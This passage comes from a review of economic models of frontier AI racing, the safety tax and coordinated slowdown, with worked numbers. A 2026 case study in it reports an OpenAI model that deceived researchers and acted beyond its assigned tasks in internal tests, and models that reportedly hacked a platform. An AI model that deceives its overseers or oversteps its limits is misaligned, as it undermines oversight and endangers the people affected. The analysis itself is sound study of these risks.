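| Wait | Wait | 0.03 | 0.14 |

If the technologies are identical, one firm's release shows both firms whether the technology is safe, but only the releasing firm bears the risk. Each firm therefore waits, whatever the other does, and both get a payoff of 0.03 when they could have had 0.07. If the technologies are unrelated, a firm has to release its own product to learn whether it is safe. Both firms releasing early is then an equilibrium, and it is better for them than the equilibrium in which both wait.

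Similarity can therefore cause haste or delay. It encourages haste when tests are good and the first firm keeps much of the market, and delay when tests are poor and the first firm's advantage is small. With L = 1 and equally weighted periods, Choi and colleagues find that haste can be the only equilibrium, against the firms' joint interest, if

k > u / (2(1 − u))

The first firm must keep more than 64% of the market at u = 0.56 and more than 82% at u = 0.62. No market share is large enough once u exceeds two thirds. Fear of missing out can still make firms rush somewhat beyond these limits, but above u = 0.73, firms wait whether they compete or cooperate.

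The delay is excessive only when judged by the firms' joint profit. In the example with identical technologies, early release causes harm with probability 62%. If both firms wait and test, an unsafe product reaches the market only if at least one test misses the problem, which happens with probability of about 32%. Society does better with the delay if the harm from an accident exceeds 1.25 times the value of a safe technology in one period. Choi and colleagues prove more generally that welfare is highest when no firm releases early, provided the harm is large enough and the two periods count about equally, so the main problem for catastrophic risks is early release rather than excessive delay.

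To reduce it, they suggest raising firms' liability in line with the harm, supporting open models to shrink the first firm's advantage, and giving academic researchers more computing power so that AI systems become less alike. But open models might make AI systems more alike, because more firms could then build on the same few systems.

Liability deters haste in the model of Choi and colleagues because a firm that waits escapes the loss. A firm in Tan's model can't escape the loss by waiting, so the cost of disaster has no effect on haste there. Choi and colleagues also assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product and that everyone learns from the accident, which suits faulty software or self-driving cars. Tan describes global ruin, after which nobody could use the lessons.

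### OpenAI's delays in 2026

In a real example of delay, OpenAI said on 18 August 2026 that it was pausing some work on its models over safety concerns. Days earlier, its rival Anthropic had insisted that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had stopped training new models for two weeks after some of its models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune also reported that OpenAI had delayed the release of GPT-6 Astra by some weeks. The model came out on 3 September.

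OpenAI had planned to release its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release the model, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. In November OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter safety requirements were slowing its releases.

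The case shows that a leading developer will sometimes delay a product for safety while its rivals keep going, so the race had not removed all the value of waiting. It resembles the model of Choi and colleagues more than Tan's because a firm tested its product, got a bad result and held the product back. OpenAI's potential losses were also largely private. A deceptive model could have driven away customers and damaged the company's reputation shortly before an expected stock market listing, and such losses do not cancel out.

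The size of the safety tax is much harder to infer. The gap of about a month between the planned release and the next model doesn't measure it, since GPT-6.2 Astra was a different model and OpenAI might have released it in November anyway. The delay also cost OpenAI fairly little, because it could keep selling the three other GPT-6 models it had launched in September. Part of the cost may not have been a safety tax, as customers have little use for an agent that ignores instructions. The case doesn't reveal the safety learning rate, λ, either. Estimating it would require knowing how much the probability of a disaster fell during the delay, and OpenAI's statements give only the dates.

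## Setting the pace of development against safety progress, 2026

In the waiting models, a developer decides once when to deploy. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let two firms change their speed at any moment and see each other's changes, so a firm that slows down can speed up again if its rival doesn't slow down too.

Fudenberg and Koh's paper responds to a public debate about slowing AI development. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary (Fortune, 2026). On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that capabilities should progress more slowly so that risk prevention could keep up (Amodei, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI quickly agreed, according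 to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Fudenberg and Koh ask whether firms that care only about profit would slow down if no government forced them to.

### A moving safety threshold

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). Its capability is the sum of its past speeds, so one unit of capability is a year's work at full speed. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research and institutions, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1.

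There is no risk while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm passes it, both firms face a hazard rate λ of a disaster that permanently ends their profits. The hazard can jump at the threshold, rise with distance above it, or both. A system above the threshold stays dangerous until safety catches up, so pausing doesn't remove the danger immediately.

Before a disaster, a firm earns a yearly profit of

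exp(α × own capability − β × rival's capability)

where α is greater than β and both are positive. (They are unrelated to the elasticities in the budget models.) Development has no direct cost, so safety costs a firm only the profit growth it gives up by going slower.

Let α = 0.3, β = 0.1, g = 0.5 and the discount rate r = 0.25. A year at full speed then raises a firm's own profit by 35% and cuts its rival's by about 10%.

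### Racing together or pacing together

Suppose the firms are level with each other and exactly at the threshold. If both pace, meaning that they move at speed g and stay at the threshold, their profits grow at a rate of g(α − β) with no risk. If both race, profits grow faster, at α − β, but the hazard works like extra discounting. In multiples of current yearly profit, the two outcomes are worth

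pacing: 1 / (r − g(α − β))

racing: 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)

Pacing is worth more if its denominator is smaller, which gives

λ > (1 − g)(α − β)

The right side is the profit growth that the firms give up by pacing together, which is 0.1 per year in the example. Pacing is worth 6.7 years of current profit, while racing is worth 10 years at a hazard of 0.05 and 4 years at a hazard of 0.2.

At a hazard of 0.05, both firms prefer a race that is certain to end in disaster, after 20 years on average. Discounting makes the distant loss small, and the firms count only their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also took some of society's losses into account.

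When the hazard rises with distance, the same comparison works with the effective hazard. The effective hazard is the constant hazard at which racing from the threshold is worth as much as it is under the rising hazard.

### What a firm does when it is ahead or behind

Comparing the two outcomes doesn't show that either is an equilibrium, because a firm might gain by departing from it. Fudenberg and Koh therefore define two strategies that cover every situation. Under the racing strategy, a firm always moves at full speed.

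Under the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind races until it catches up. A firm that is ahead chooses how far above the threshold to go, then pauses until safety or its rival catches up. Two firms that are level with each other race below the threshold, pace at it, and pause slightly above it. If they are far above it, they race, because waiting for safety would take too long.

In the example with a constant hazard of 0.2, "far" means more than about one unit of capability, a gap that safety progress would take two years to close. At a hazard of 0.12, firms would pause for at most seven months. The pacing strategy therefore protects firms only if they adopt it before capability gets too far ahead of safety.

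### Why slowing need not lose the race

If a leader at the threshold slows to the speed of safety progress, a racing rival half a unit behind catches up in one year. The next table gives the value to the leader, in multiples of its current yearly profit.

| Hazard | Leader keeps racing | Leader paces until caught, then both race | Leader paces until caught, then both pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 6.4 |
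| 0.12 | 5.9 | 5.7 | 6.4 |
| 0.20 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 6.4 |

At a hazard of 0.12, the leader gains by slowing down if its rival also slows, and loses if its rival keeps racing. Unlike a cautious team in a model where each team chooses once, the leader gives up only its lead and can speed up again if the rival passes the threshold.

A bigger lead can make a leader less willing to slow down. At the same hazard of 0.12, a leader more than 1.6 units ahead would race forever, because slowing down would mean losing profit growth for the more than three years its rival would need to catch up. In the 2013 model with public information, by contrast, a larger lead makes the leader safer.

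### The three regions

The last row of the table shows why a second cutoff exists. At a hazard of 0.2, the leader gains by slowing for a year even if its rival never slows. Its own slower progress costs it (1 − g)α in profit growth, while the rival's effect on its profit is the same either way. Slowing alone therefore pays if

λ > (1 − g)α

which is 0.15 in the example. In this model the alignment tax depends on the rival's response. A firm that paces alone gives up 0.15 of profit growth per year, and a firm whose rival paces too gives up only 0.10, since the rival's slower progress does it less harm.

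| Effective hazard | In the example | Which strategies form an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.10 | Racing only |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.10 to 0.15 | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 0.15 | Pacing only |

The middle region matters most for policy. At a hazard of 0.12, two firms that start level at the threshold face either no danger or a 70% chance of disaster within ten years, with the same technology and profits. Both prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* quotes remarks from January 2026 by two AI company heads that fit this description. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if all competitors joined. Amodei agreed, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Public calls for pacing don't change payoffs in the model, though they could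 change what each firm expects of the other.

A much simpler game has the same three regions. Fernández Domingos and Han calculated the equilibria for a version of their race in which each player is either always safe or always unsafe. Mutual safety is an equilibrium when the maximum risk is above about 52%, and mutual unsafe play is an equilibrium when it is below about 92%. At two of the three risk levels in their experiment, 60% and 90%, both are equilibria. This may help explain why participants behaved so similarly at those two levels, but the calculation doesn't account for participants being able to mix safe and unsafe moves.

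The "pacing only" result does not rule out all racing. Fudenberg and Koh require each strategy to be a firm's best choice in every situation that could arise, including when one firm is ahead. Above the second cutoff, the racing strategy fails this requirement because a leader at the threshold would slow down. But if two level firms each expect the other to race whatever happens, neither gains by slowing, since the rival would pass the threshold anyway. Mutual racing is therefore still a Nash equilibrium from a level start, even at a very high hazard. The theorem also compares only two strategies and leaves open whether there are other equilibria that involve some racing.

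### Faster safety progress

Fudenberg and Koh prove that faster safety progress favours pacing, or at least never favours racing. Faster progress reduces the growth a firm gives up by staying at the threshold, but it also keeps racing firms closer to the threshold, which makes racing less dangerous if the hazard rises with distance from it.

The table shows both cutoffs for a hazard that jumps to a constant level at the threshold and for one that starts at zero and rises steadily. For the rising hazard, the cutoffs apply to the slope, which is the hazard added per unit of distance.

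| Safety speed g | Constant hazard: pacing possible from | Constant hazard: racing possible up to | Rising hazard: pacing possible from | Rising hazard: racing possible up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.043 | 0.088 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.023 | 0.045 |
| 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.023 |
| Close to 1 | Close to 0 | Close to 0 | 0.010 | 0.015 |

With a rising hazard, racing remains an equilibrium at any slope up to 0.015, even if safety progresses almost as fast as capabilities can. As g approaches 1, the danger of racing and the extra profit from it shrink together, so neither outweighs the other. With a constant hazard, faster safety progress can remove the racing equilibrium, as it does at a hazard of 0.12 once g exceeds 0.6. Whether better safety research can end a race without coordination therefore depends on whether the first step past the threshold is already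 dangerous.

More patient firms are also more inclined to pace when the hazard rises during the race, because the worst dangers come late. If the hazard is constant, patience does not affect the cutoffs.

Part of Amodei's case for slowing is that AI now speeds up the development of its successors. The model fixes the top speed at 1. Raising it to 1.2, with everything else unchanged, would raise the constant-hazard cutoffs from 0.10 and 0.15 to 0.14 and 0.21. A pair of firms facing a hazard of 0.12 would then have only the racing equilibrium. If AI also sped up safety research by 20%, to g = 0.6, the cutoffs would still rise, but only to 0.12 and 0.18. Safety progress would have to speed up by 40% to keep the cutoffs at 0.10 and 0.15.

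### How much danger an equilibrium can contain

Firms could also base their choices on the whole history of the race instead of only their current positions. The simplest such strategy is a grim trigger like the one in the repeated RAND game, in which firms respond to any departure from pacing by racing permanently. If the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, this threat supports permanent pacing exactly when, at every point on the path, pacing is worth at least as much to each firm as racing. In the example, this condition gives the same lower cutoff of 0.1. The result also holds for many other profit formulas.

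Fudenberg and Koh then derive a ceiling on the probability of disaster by any date, which holds in all equilibria of this more general kind. If one firm pauses, its rival takes the lead and controls the risk. A disaster would end the rival's profits too, so the rival has some reason to be careful, and this care guarantees the paused firm a minimum payoff. An equilibrium with too much early danger would give a firm less than it could get by pausing, so it cannot exist.

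The ceiling applies only if r exceeds α and g exceeds one half, and the worked example meets neither condition. Even where it applies, the ceiling is lower than the probability of disaster in a full race only if pausing guarantees a firm more than racing does. So it is better read as a proof that shared danger limits recklessness than as a forecast.

If the effective hazard is below the first cutoff and firms discount the future heavily enough, two firms that start tied at the threshold race forever in every equilibrium. The example, which has a hazard of 0.05, does not meet the discounting condition, so the theorems rule out permanent pacing in that case but not temporary restraint.

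Cooperation between the firms does not necessarily make the public safer either. For some parameter values, both firms can earn more by taking turns, with one racing past the threshold while the other waits, than by pacing. This requires r + λ to be less than α, so the firms must be more patient, or the gains from development larger, than in the example.

### Hidden capabilities

So far, each firm has always seen its rival's true capability, but real developers have unreleased internal models. Fudenberg and Koh add a deployment lag L, during which a new model is invisible to the rival and produces neither profit nor danger. A firm that secretly races through the lag builds a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can respond.

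The longest lag that still allows pacing in the example, with a constant hazard, is as follows.

| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing is an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 0.105 | 8 months |
| 0.11 | 1.4 years |
| 0.12 | 3.2 years |
| 0.14 | 9.8 years |
| 0.15 or more | Any lag |

With these numbers, a lag of a few months would undermine pacing only if the hazard were just above the lower cutoff. But the numbers are invented, and the extension leaves out accidents caused by models a firm has not yet deployed, which would make secret development more dangerous.

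Outside observers could shorten the lag. Amodei proposes that every leading company give independent evaluators the same kind of access employees have, and he committed Anthropic to doing so without waiting for others. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) reports that such evaluators have started work at Anthropic. Fudenberg and Koh use the same arrangement as their example of how a firm could benefit from committing to reveal its progress. For outside evaluation to sustain pacing, rivals would have to learn what the evaluators see, or at least learn quickly that a firm had sped up.

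Faster information does not always help in the sister model, *Racing to Ruin*, where a firm that stops can never restart. Each firm wants both to stop but would rather stop second, after confirming that its rival has stopped. Quick detection reduces what a firm loses by going first, because the rival soon sees the stop, but it also reduces what a firm loses by waiting. When firms have moderate doubts about whether their rival would ever stop, shortening the detection lag can first destroy an equilibrium with early stopping and then, at shorter lags, restore it. The ability to restart therefore matters a great deal, because it makes the loss from a mistaken attempt at restraint much smaller.

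### Two firms and no finishing line

Slowing is relatively safe for the leader in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* partly because no rival can reach a capability that ends the race. A leader that loses its lead only earns less for a while. If the first firm to reach some capability level took the whole market or gained lasting military dominance, a leader close to that level would risk far more by letting its rival catch up. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to competition between the United States and China, where the assumption that nobody can win outright is especially doubtful.

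The restriction to two firms also matters, because the most capable firm alone determines the danger. With ten firms, one that kept racing could expose the other nine to disaster, so each would have to monitor all the others and expect them to show restraint.

The firms in the model also know exactly where the threshold is and how dangerous it is to pass it. If two developers disagreed about either, both could believe they were pacing while one regarded the other as racing. The model also assumes that no one funds safety progress, which advances at the same speed whatever the firms do. A year's pause gains the same amount of safety whenever it happens, whereas Amodei argues that slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little because the AI systems of that time were too weak to reveal much about dangerous behaviour.

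Even if the theory is right, nobody knows which region the industry is in, because nobody has measured the hazard beyond the threshold or the effect of a rival's progress on profits. Amodei doesn't rely on pacing to enforce itself. His September plan calls for government support because some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult, and his November essay proposes legislation that would include speed limits on AI systems improving themselves. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that such intervention could mainly protect the profits of established firms. But in the region where racing is the only equilibrium, level firms would not keep pacing voluntarily, so some outside rule or payment would have to change their incentives.

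## Safety research that makes later safety cheaper, 2024 to 2026

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety progresses at the same speed no matter how much the firms spend. In other recent work, safety research that developers do early lowers the safety tax or the danger they face later.

### A tax that changes with capability

*Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) treats the alignment tax as varying with capability. It measures capability by the total that developers have invested in it. The tax at any point is the total they must have invested in safety by then to avert the danger, divided by their total investment in capability. At a tax of 10%, they must have spent $10 on safety for every $100 spent on capability.

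Some problems are "once-and-done". For example, once engineers had found fire-resistant materials, they could use them in much larger buildings at little extra cost. Others, such as computer security, are ongoing, because each change to the underlying systems opens new routes of attack. Most problems combine the two. Error-correcting codes solved the problem of noisy signals, but they still make every transmission slightly less efficient.

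Suppose developers must spend $20 million on research to solve a safety problem by the time they have spent $100 million on capability. Ordinary precautions cost another 1% of capability spending throughout. The required tax then peaks at 21% when capability spending reaches $100 million, falls to 3% at $1 billion and 1.2% at $10 billion, and approaches 1% in the long run.

Cotton-Barratt guesses that whether developers can coordinate to pay for safety depends most on the height of the peak, then on how suddenly it arrives, how long it lasts and the long-run level. In the example, developers who have spent only 1% as much on safety as on capability when their capability spending reaches $90 million must put two thirds of their next $30 million into safety. If they had spent 21% as much from the start, they would need no sudden change.

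Because no amount of spending removes all risk, the essay also draws a separate curve for each level of risk that developers might accept. The curves lie close together for a well-understood technology and far apart for one like AI, where nobody knows how hard the problem is. Cotton-Barratt expects the peak for AI to come when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. The essay describes what safety requires but does not model whether competing developers would fund it. A once-and-done solution gives each developer a reason to let someone else fund it, since all of them can use it afterwards.

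### Paying to learn faster

Tan sketches an extension of the waiting model in which each developer chooses how much to spend on its own safety research. The formula is still s = 1 − exp(−λt), but the learning rate λ now rises with the developer's spending k, and each further dollar raises it by less. For example, if λ grows with the square root of k, doubling the learning rate takes four times the spending.

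In the earlier example, with a prize of 50, a deployment cost of 10 and a disaster cost of 100, suppose one developer raises its λ from 0.2 to 0.4. If it deploys after five years, its system has an 86% chance of being safe instead of 63%. Its expected payoff rises from −15.2 to 19.7 before the cost of the research. Its rival's rises from −36.8 to −13.5, so the rival gets 40% of the total benefit without paying for the research. But if the rival deploys first, using its own methods, the research benefits neither developer.

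Tan expects unequal spending to explain the saviour premium, a developer's extra reason to lead when it believes its system is safer than its rival's. The example suggests that if the difference in safety is real and both developers know about it, the less safe one has an equally strong reason to let the other lead. It would rather follow than lead until 5.3 years have passed, so the safer developer can wait almost that long, and the danger falls to 12%, compared with 80% when both learn at the same rate. The saviour premium speeds up the race only if each developer thinks its own system is safer, which may well be the usual case.

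### Computing power, capability and safety knowledge

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan includes safety research in a model of a race between several labs. The race starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts in every field. Capability F goes from 0 to 1 during the race.

Each lab divides its computing power C between customers, capability research (a share x) and safety research (a share y). The three shares add up to 1. C doubles every six months whatever the lab does. Capability rises at a speed

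v = R(F)·√(xC)

so four times the computing power makes research twice as fast. R(F) rises tenfold over the period because better models speed up research on their successors.

Safety research builds a stock of knowledge S, which grows each month by

0.086 × (½ + ½√(y/0.05))

At the usual 5% safety share, half of the learning needs no dedicated computing power. The other half grows with the square root of the share, so raising the share from 5% to 20% makes learning 1.5 times as fast.

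Knowledge then lowers the hazard rate of a disaster:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F)·v]·exp(−S)

The first term, which Gan calls state hazard, is the danger of having a system of a given capability in use, and it accumulates every month. The second, step hazard, is the danger of training a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet, and it depends on how far capability advances. Slower research therefore adds state hazard but not step hazard. Knowledge reduces both, and never fades or becomes outdated. At a 5% safety share, it halves the hazard at every later level about every eight months.

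Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives H, and the disaster probability is 1 − exp(−H).

Research at a constant share x takes T months, where

2^(T/12) = 1 + 1.83·√(0.5/x)

At x = 50%, T is 18 months. Halving the research share delays arrival only to 22.1 months, because a slower lab does its later research with more chips. With constant computing power, the square root would give 25.5 months.

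### Where the numbers come from

Gan takes several inputs from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in August 2026. These inputs are judgments about a scenario, and nobody has estimated them from data.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the period at full speed | 18 months | AI Futures Project |
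| Disaster probability at full speed | 75% | AI Futures Project |
| Disaster probability under strict safety rules | 40% | AI Futures Project |
| Number of labs | 3 | AI Futures Project |
| Shares for research, safety and customers | 50%, 5%, 45% | Assumed |
| Part of the danger that is state hazard | Half | Assumed |
| Part of the danger in the upper half of the capability range | Three quarters | Assumed |
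| Commercial prize as a share of the labs' total value | Half | Assumed |
| Discount rate | 0.25% a month | Assumed |

Gan derives the safety learning rate, 0.086 a month, from the 40% figure by treating that figure as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start of the period, during which safety research continues but computing power stops growing. The AI Futures Project's judgment was about a system of safety rules, so the figure could be interpreted differently, which would give a different learning rate.

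### Why racing labs don't slow down

A disaster at any lab destroys every lab's payoff. If there is no disaster, each lab keeps a business of fixed value and may also win the commercial prize. A logistic contest between arrival dates determines the winner, with decisiveness m = 0.075 per month. At this value, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5, and a lab one year ahead of two rivals that are tied with each other wins 55% of the time.

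The equilibrium depends on what Gan calls the value of a month, which is the amount by which one more month of delay lowers the total hazard H. In the baseline this value falls as labs slow down. Racing labs stop slowing when it has fallen to

n·r + m(n − 1)π

where n is the number of labs, r the discount rate and π the prize's share of the labs' total value. With three labs, this is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. A common rule that sets one research share for all the labs, to maximise their joint payoff, continues slowing them until the value of a month is only r, or 0.25%.

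The term n·r exceeds r because a lab that slows down alone makes only its own system safer. With three labs, slowing down alone removes a third of the danger that a common delay would remove, yet the lab waits just as long. The other term comes from the contest, since a lab that slows down alone becomes less likely to win the prize, whereas a common delay leaves every lab's chance unchanged.

Racing takes 18 months, which is an input because Gan chose m so that racing labs would put 50% of their computing power into capability research. Under a common rule, the resulting time is 69 months. Each lab then puts only 0.06% of its computing power into capability research, and the disaster probability falls from 75% to 6%.

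If the prize did not depend on speed, the labs would take 55 months even without a common rule, and the danger would be 12%. Removing the contest therefore closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If the labs first fully accounted for the danger their speed creates, removing the contest would close only 39% of the gap. Gan's average over the two orders, 65%, is a fairer measure of the contest's importance.

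One lab achieves little by slowing down alone. If it adopts the 0.06% share, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the danger falls to 57%. Gan finds that publishing all capability research immediately would slow the labs as much as a common rule, because each lab's research would advance every lab's system and no lab could get ahead. In practice, labs publish late and keep some research private. Publication also helps foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

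### Pace against budget share

Labs could instead keep racing and spend more on safety. Gan considers a rule that raises every lab's safety share from 5% to 25%. This lowers the danger under racing from 75% to 53.6%. With a common research share and the same 25% for safety, the danger is 4.1%.

The next table shows why the two results differ so much. The paper does not list the second row, the fifth column, or the shares and dates in the last row, but these also follow from Gan's equations.

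| Case | Research share | Safety share | Months | Hazard of the final system divided by | Disaster probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 5% | 18 | 5 | 75% |
| More safety, same pace | 50% | 25% | 18 | 12 | 46% |
| More safety, labs free to race | 75% | 25% | 16 | 9 | 54% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 5% | 30 | 13 | 47% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 5% | 69 | 380 | 6% |
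| Common rule, more safety | 0.8% | 25% | 47 | 700 | 4% |

Increasing the safety share fivefold speeds up learning by only 62%. A race that lasts almost four times as long gives labs almost four times as much knowledge, and the hazard falls exponentially with knowledge. Labs also respond to the larger safety share by racing faster, which offsets about a quarter of the improvement.

However, the comparison between 53.6% and 4.1% is between a 16-month race and a delay of more than two years. At an unchanged pace, a fivefold increase in the safety share lowers the danger about as much as a 12-month delay. Pace has the larger effect mainly because the common rule changes it so much.

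That drastic delay hurts the labs little because their modeled payoffs leave out income from customers. Finishing 51 months later reduces the payoffs only through discounting, by about 12% of the final value. The payoffs also leave out what the public loses by waiting for better AI. At the other extreme, racing labs with a 25% safety share put all their remaining computing power into research and serve no customers. Real labs that depend on revenue would probably devote much less of it to research, so the 53.6% may be too high.

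The formula for learning matters even more. If all learning needed dedicated computing power and rose in proportion to the safety share, a 25% share at the racing pace would cut the danger to below 3%, which is lower than under the common rule with a 5% share, and the budget share would matter more than pace. Gan's formula also makes learning depend on the share of computing power, not the amount, so a lab with about a thousand times as many chips after five years learns no faster from a 5% share. If learning grew with the number of chips, waiting would become even more valuable.

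Labs can also combine delay with a much larger safety budget. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) studies a single lab that first puts all its computing power into safety and then follows the full-speed path up to a year late. Computing power quadruples in a year, so the lab can reproduce that path with an eighth of its chips instead of half. If the rest continue to work on safety, the danger falls to 8%, even if safety research is less productive than in the baseline. A delay of the same length with a 5% safety share leaves the danger at 47%. The drawback of the larger safety budget is that customers get nothing for at least two years.

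### Taking the chips from customers or from research

In models that divide resources only between safety and speed, such as the one by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, safety takes resources from speed. A lab that also serves customers can instead take resources from those services. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan asks which source requires the smaller sacrifice when a regulator limits both delay and the loss of services to customers.

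Moving chips from customers to safety research doesn't delay any capabilities. Taking the chips from capability research does, which gives safety knowledge longer to accumulate, but customers then wait longer for better models and for the chips that become available when capability research no longer needs them. Gan compares the two sources after customers have given up enough chips to raise the safety share from 5% to 14.8%. From that point, moving another unit to safety reduces the hazard by 25% more if it comes from capability research than if it comes from customers.

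Whether taking chips from research is worth the delay depends on what happens to the research chips after the period ends. If they can serve customers immediately, customers' share of all computing power will rise to 95%, so a delay sacrifices more and it is better to take chips from customers. If the research chips cannot be converted, customers' share stays at 45% and it is better to take chips from research. The two options are equal when customers' share after the period is 63.5%.

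Safety spending should also come early relative to spending on customers, because knowledge gained in the first months reduces all the later hazard, whereas chips given to customers are worth more once models have improved. If research is left unchanged and early safety work uses chips that would have gone to customers, the danger falls from 75% to 51%. Customers lose services worth about two months of the original period's average. The result assumes that safety knowledge carries over fully to stronger systems. If much of it became obsolete, early spending would reduce the danger less.

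### A lower risk and the limits of the fit

A 75% chance of disaster is near the top of published estimates. Gan therefore repeats the race calculation with 25%, Samotsvety Forecasting's estimate of the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100. With this lower starting figure, the strict safety rules cut the danger to 10%, compared with 40% in the earlier calculation.

| | Baseline | Lower risk |
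|---|---|---|
| Disaster probability when racing | 75% | 25% |
| Disaster probability under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Length of the period under a common rule | 69 months | 48 months |
| Value of a month at which racing labs stop slowing | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| Gap closed by removing the contest, average of both orders | 65% | 44% |

A common rule still slows the labs a great deal, but on average less than half of the gap now comes from the contest, and most comes from each lab ignoring part of the danger it creates.

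Below a full-speed risk of about 11.8%, the model cannot reproduce the assumed race. Delay removes so little danger that labs would put more than 50% into research even if speed did nothing to help them win. Median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10%, which is below this limit. Gan points out that those estimates are not conditional on a full-speed race and should therefore be lower than estimates that are, but the difference would have to be large enough to bring the full-speed risk above the limit.

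The fit also fails if the period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months. The AI Futures Project's forecasts for this period have medians between 9 and 18 months, so some fall in the range the model cannot fit. In a nine-month period, a lab whose rivals choose 50% would do better by stopping almost completely or by putting everything into research. If the contest stays at its baseline strength, there is an equilibrium, but in it labs put 95% into research and customers again get nothing. These failures mean that the assumed 50% share cannot be an equilibrium under the model's other assumptions, not that short races are safe.

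### When delay adds danger

In the baseline, slowing down reduces risk because most of the danger comes from the most capable systems, and the extra months let knowledge accumulate before labs build them.

Suppose instead that AI is equally dangerous at every capability level and that training stronger systems adds no danger of its own. Knowledge then depends only on the date, so slowing down adds months at the end, each with some remaining hazard, without lowering the hazard in any earlier month. Because Gan counts no danger after the period ends, the safest policy is to finish as soon as possible.

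Delay also adds danger if safety research is too unproductive. With no learning, every month of delay adds exposure, and neither racing labs nor labs under a common rule would slow down. Even with some learning, at the point Gan uses to compare customers with research, slowing capability research raises the total hazard if safety research is less than about a sixth as productive as in the baseline. Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured this productivity, so whether slowing down raises or lowers the total hazard is the same kind of judgment as the 75% and the 40%.

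## The same race solved under different forms of the tax

The models described so far differ in their payoffs, their information and their rule for choosing the winner, as well as in what teams give up for safety, so comparing their results doesn't show how much depends on the form of the tax. The calculation below varies only the form of the tax and holds everything else fixed. It is an illustration and does not come from any of the papers.

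### Balancing safety against the chance of winning

Each of n equally capable teams chooses a safety level s once. A team's performance p(s) falls as s rises, and its chance of winning is p(s)^m divided by the sum of this quantity over all teams. Only the winner can cause a disaster. As before, a team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − e and a disaster at 0. Teams do not discount the future, so a delay harms a team only by lowering its chance of winning.

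Suppose all teams choose the same s and one of them cuts its safety by a small amount ε. Its performance rises by the fraction −ε·p′(s)/p(s), where p′(s) is the slope of the performance function, which is negative. Its chance of winning rises by m(n − 1)/n² times that fraction. As in the 2013 model, the gain from these extra victories, each worth es, must equal the danger added in the 1/n of races that the team would have won anyway:

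es · m(n − 1)/n² · (−p′(s)/p(s)) = 1/n

Rearranging gives

−s·p′(s)/p(s) = n / (me(n − 1))

The left side is the elasticity of performance with respect to safety, the percentage gain in performance from a one percent cut in safety. The right side is the highest elasticity at which teams will not cut safety further. If the elasticity is still below this limit at s = 1, every team chooses full safety.

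The condition covers only small changes in safety, and a team might do better with a large one. But in all the forms of the tax below, the elasticity rises with s, so each team's payoff has a single peak. The solution is therefore the team's best choice among all safety levels.

Decisiveness and enmity appear only as the product m·e, so halving one has the same effect on safety as halving the other. The number of teams matters less, because n/(n − 1) falls only from 2 to 1 as n grows from two towards infinity. Adding any number of rivals to a two-team race therefore reduces safety no more than doubling its decisiveness would.

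### Four forms of the tax

The next table applies the condition to two teams. If a formula in the last column gives more than 1, the teams choose full safety.

| Form of the tax | Performance p(s) | Elasticity | Equilibrium safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear drag | 1 − τs | τs/(1 − τs) | 2/(τ(me + 2)) |
| Constant percentage loss | exp(−κs) | κs | 2/(κme) |
| Proportional delay | 1/(1 + δs) | δs/(1 + δs) | 2/(δ(me − 2)), or 1 if me ≤ 2 |
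| Budget split | (1 − s)^β | βs/(1 − s) | 2/(βme + 2) |

Each point of safety removes a fixed amount of performance under a linear drag, and a fixed percentage of the remaining performance under a constant percentage loss. Here κ is the rate of that percentage loss, whereas in the earlier model of safety breakthroughs it was the risk per point of performance. A proportional delay lengthens development by a fraction δs, and p is the resulting speed. In the budget split, a team spends a share s of its budget on safety and the rest on performance, which has elasticity β with respect to that spending.

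To make the first three forms comparable, we assume that full safety halves performance in each, which gives τ = 0.5, κ = ln 2 ≈ 0.69 and δ = 1. In the budget split, full safety takes the whole budget, and we set β = 0.5. With e = 1, the disaster probabilities are as follows.

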